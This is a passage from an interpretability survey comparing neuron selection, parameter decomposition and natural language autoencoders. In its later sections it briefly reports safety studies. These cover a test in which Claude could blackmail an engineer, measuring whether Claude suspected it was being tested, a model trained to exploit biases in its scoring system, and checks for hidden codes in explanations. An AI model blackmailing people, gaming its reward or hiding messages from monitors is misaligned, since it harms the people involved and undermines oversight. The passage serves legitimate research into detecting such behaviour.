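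Arora and colleagues also used a cut-off, keeping only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the most likely next tokens, and they excluded 12 neurons by hand. As with the ten weak latents described earlier, such a cut-off can remove every neuron behind an idea if the idea is spread across many neurons that each contribute little. The researchers say that circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs a principled way to cluster them. Their later method, ADAG, clusters neurons automatically, but a researcher still chooses the number of groups.

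Choosing neurons is also a practical problem when building a detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a similarity search choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents similarly did worse than probes. Missing some fragments of the concept could explain both results, though neither comparison isolates that cause.

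### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and stay the same for every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives feature splitting as one reason to decompose weights instead of activations, since activation-based methods offer no canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms. If training encodes the mechanisms in the weights, researchers should be able to find them there.

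The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, while using as few of them as possible for each input. Apollo Research reports that the method largely recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks. However, it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together, probably because it activates a fixed number of components.

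*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method cheaper by using smaller pieces, called subcomponents. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\,q_c^\top$$

where subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $q_c$ from its input and writes the direction $p_c$ to its output. For every input $x$, training also estimates a causal importance $s_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the output depends on that subcomponent. To check these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

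$$m_c=s_c(x)+\big(1-s_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength. Training requires the subcomponents to add up to $W$ and the output to survive these random changes, while keeping the total importance low.

Requiring the subcomponents to add up to $W$ rules out one kind of splitting. An SAE could replace a broad latent for favourable remarks with three copies, each active on a third of the remarks, because its reconstruction uses only the active latents. If a single subcomponent $p\,q^\top$ handles all those remarks, three copies of it would add up to $3p\,q^\top$, when $W$ needs only $p\,q^\top$. Each copy could have a third of the strength, but then every remark would need all three, and the total importance would triple.

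Other splits remain possible. Suppose activations for "great" and "lovely" lie along perpendicular directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the model treats them the same way. One subcomponent can read both directions, or two can read one each:

$$p\,(e_1+e_2)^\top=p\,e_1^\top+p\,e_2^\top$$

In both versions, the subcomponents add up to the same weights, and each word needs only one of them. The three training requirements described above do not favor the version with a single subcomponent. The researcher also chooses $C$, the number of subcomponents available.

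Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced another version that chooses the changes adversarially, to find ones that damage the output. They used it to break down a small language model, including its attention layers, which most work with SAEs and transcoders leaves out. They also built attribution graphs for some prompts, with subcomponents as the nodes.

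### Putting the subcomponents back together

Parameter decomposition includes grouping by design. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix and reads only one direction, so a mechanism that spans two layers needs at least two subcomponents. A circular representation of the days of the week also needs at least two, because it has two dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves combining subcomponents into full components to a later step, and says that a general clustering method will be needed.

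*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* groups subcomponents by minimum description length, which means choosing the grouping that gives the shortest description of the data. Picking out one of 10,000 subcomponents takes about 13 bits, so if two are always needed together, describing them as a pair saves about 13 bits each time. This is less subjective than reading labels, but the researchers still had to choose a cut-off for when an input uses a subcomponent, which they set at a causal importance of 0.01.

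A rule based on joint use has the same weakness as activation similarity. In the example above, it would leave the subcomponents for "great" and "lovely" separate even though they write the same direction. They are needed on different inputs, so treating them as a pair saves nothing.

The opposite problem, failing to separate distinct circuits, can also occur. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The same would apply to circuits that are always used together. In both cases, as with parent and child features in an SAE, the data contain little that distinguishes the circuits.

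*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an informal case study, edits a language model with 67 million parameters through its subcomponents. Results improved immediately after a switch from a group of subcomponents whose labels mentioned German to the one whose label mentioned only German. As with SAE latents, a group chosen because its labels mention an idea can therefore work worse than one well-chosen member.

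Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) recover only the components for inputs the researcher selects, and put everything else in one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a small transformer that handles CSS, the code for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the model's full decomposition. They also report that the circuits are reproducible, which many SAE latents are not. But the researcher's choice of inputs partly defines the idea. For example, a researcher who wants the mechanism for positive sentiment has to decide beforehand whether to include "not bad at all" among the inputs.

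### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic using two language models. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a short explanation $z$. The reconstructor $R$ reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

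$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-R(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim V(x)$$

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of its earlier layers. The researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. Then the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the verbalizer's explanations, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that keep the prediction error small. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raises this to 60–80%.

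This method has no dictionary size or sparsity penalty, which together lead SAEs to split and absorb features. A description can mention enjoyment and gratitude together, or name both a broad idea and a narrow one.

However, many texts can describe the same activation. To check that the verbalizer was not hiding a code in its wording, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that there was no such code. But it also means that training gives the verbalizer little reason to use the same word for an idea each time. An explanation may mention "enjoyment" at one token and "delight" at the next, whereas latent 1289 in an SAE is the same unit every time it is active.

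Counting how often an idea occurs therefore requires deciding which phrases mean the same thing. In some studies, the researchers searched the explanations for particular words, such as names of languages. A search for "positive" would miss "enthusiasm" and "praise", just as a search of SAE labels misses fragments with other labels. In other studies, they used a language model as a grader. When they measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, the grader had to distinguish explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task in a test's format. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

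They then counted a whole transcript as showing suspicion if the grader flagged any of 50 randomly chosen tokens. Like counting an idea as present when any latent in a group is active, this rule multiplies false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 39% of transcripts with no suspicion. The actual rate seems much lower, since the grader flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. The rule can also miss cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the rule detected less suspicion than Claude expressed openly, probably because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions.

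### Fragments within an explanation

Steering through text raises the same difficulty as steering with a group of latents, because a researcher who overlooks one related word leaves part of the original idea in place. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". To change this to "mouse", researchers edited the explanation, passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. They had to replace every related word, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and even then the edit succeeded only about half the time. However, finding words in a paragraph is much easier than finding latents in a large dictionary.

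The text explanations can also mention a broad idea when the SAE latents show only parts of it. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a model that Marks and colleagues had earlier trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. SAE latents revealed single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system, which the text explanations did mention. The researchers connect this difference to the SAE's training data, which did not include the documents that describe the biases, so it may not be splitting, although it looks similar.

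Explanations often contain false details, so the researchers trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They found that repeated claims were more likely to be true, and that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones. But to count repetitions, someone must again decide whether two claims are the same. If "a Korean king" and "a ruler of the Joseon dynasty" count as one claim, more claims will seem to repeat than if only identical wording counts.

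The method also cannot show which part of an activation produced which phrase. If an explanation mentions both enjoyment and gratitude, the model may represent them separately, or the verbalizer may have described one direction in two ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were noisy. Synonyms would make this test harder to interpret, because deleting "enjoyment" may have little effect while "delight" remains in the text.
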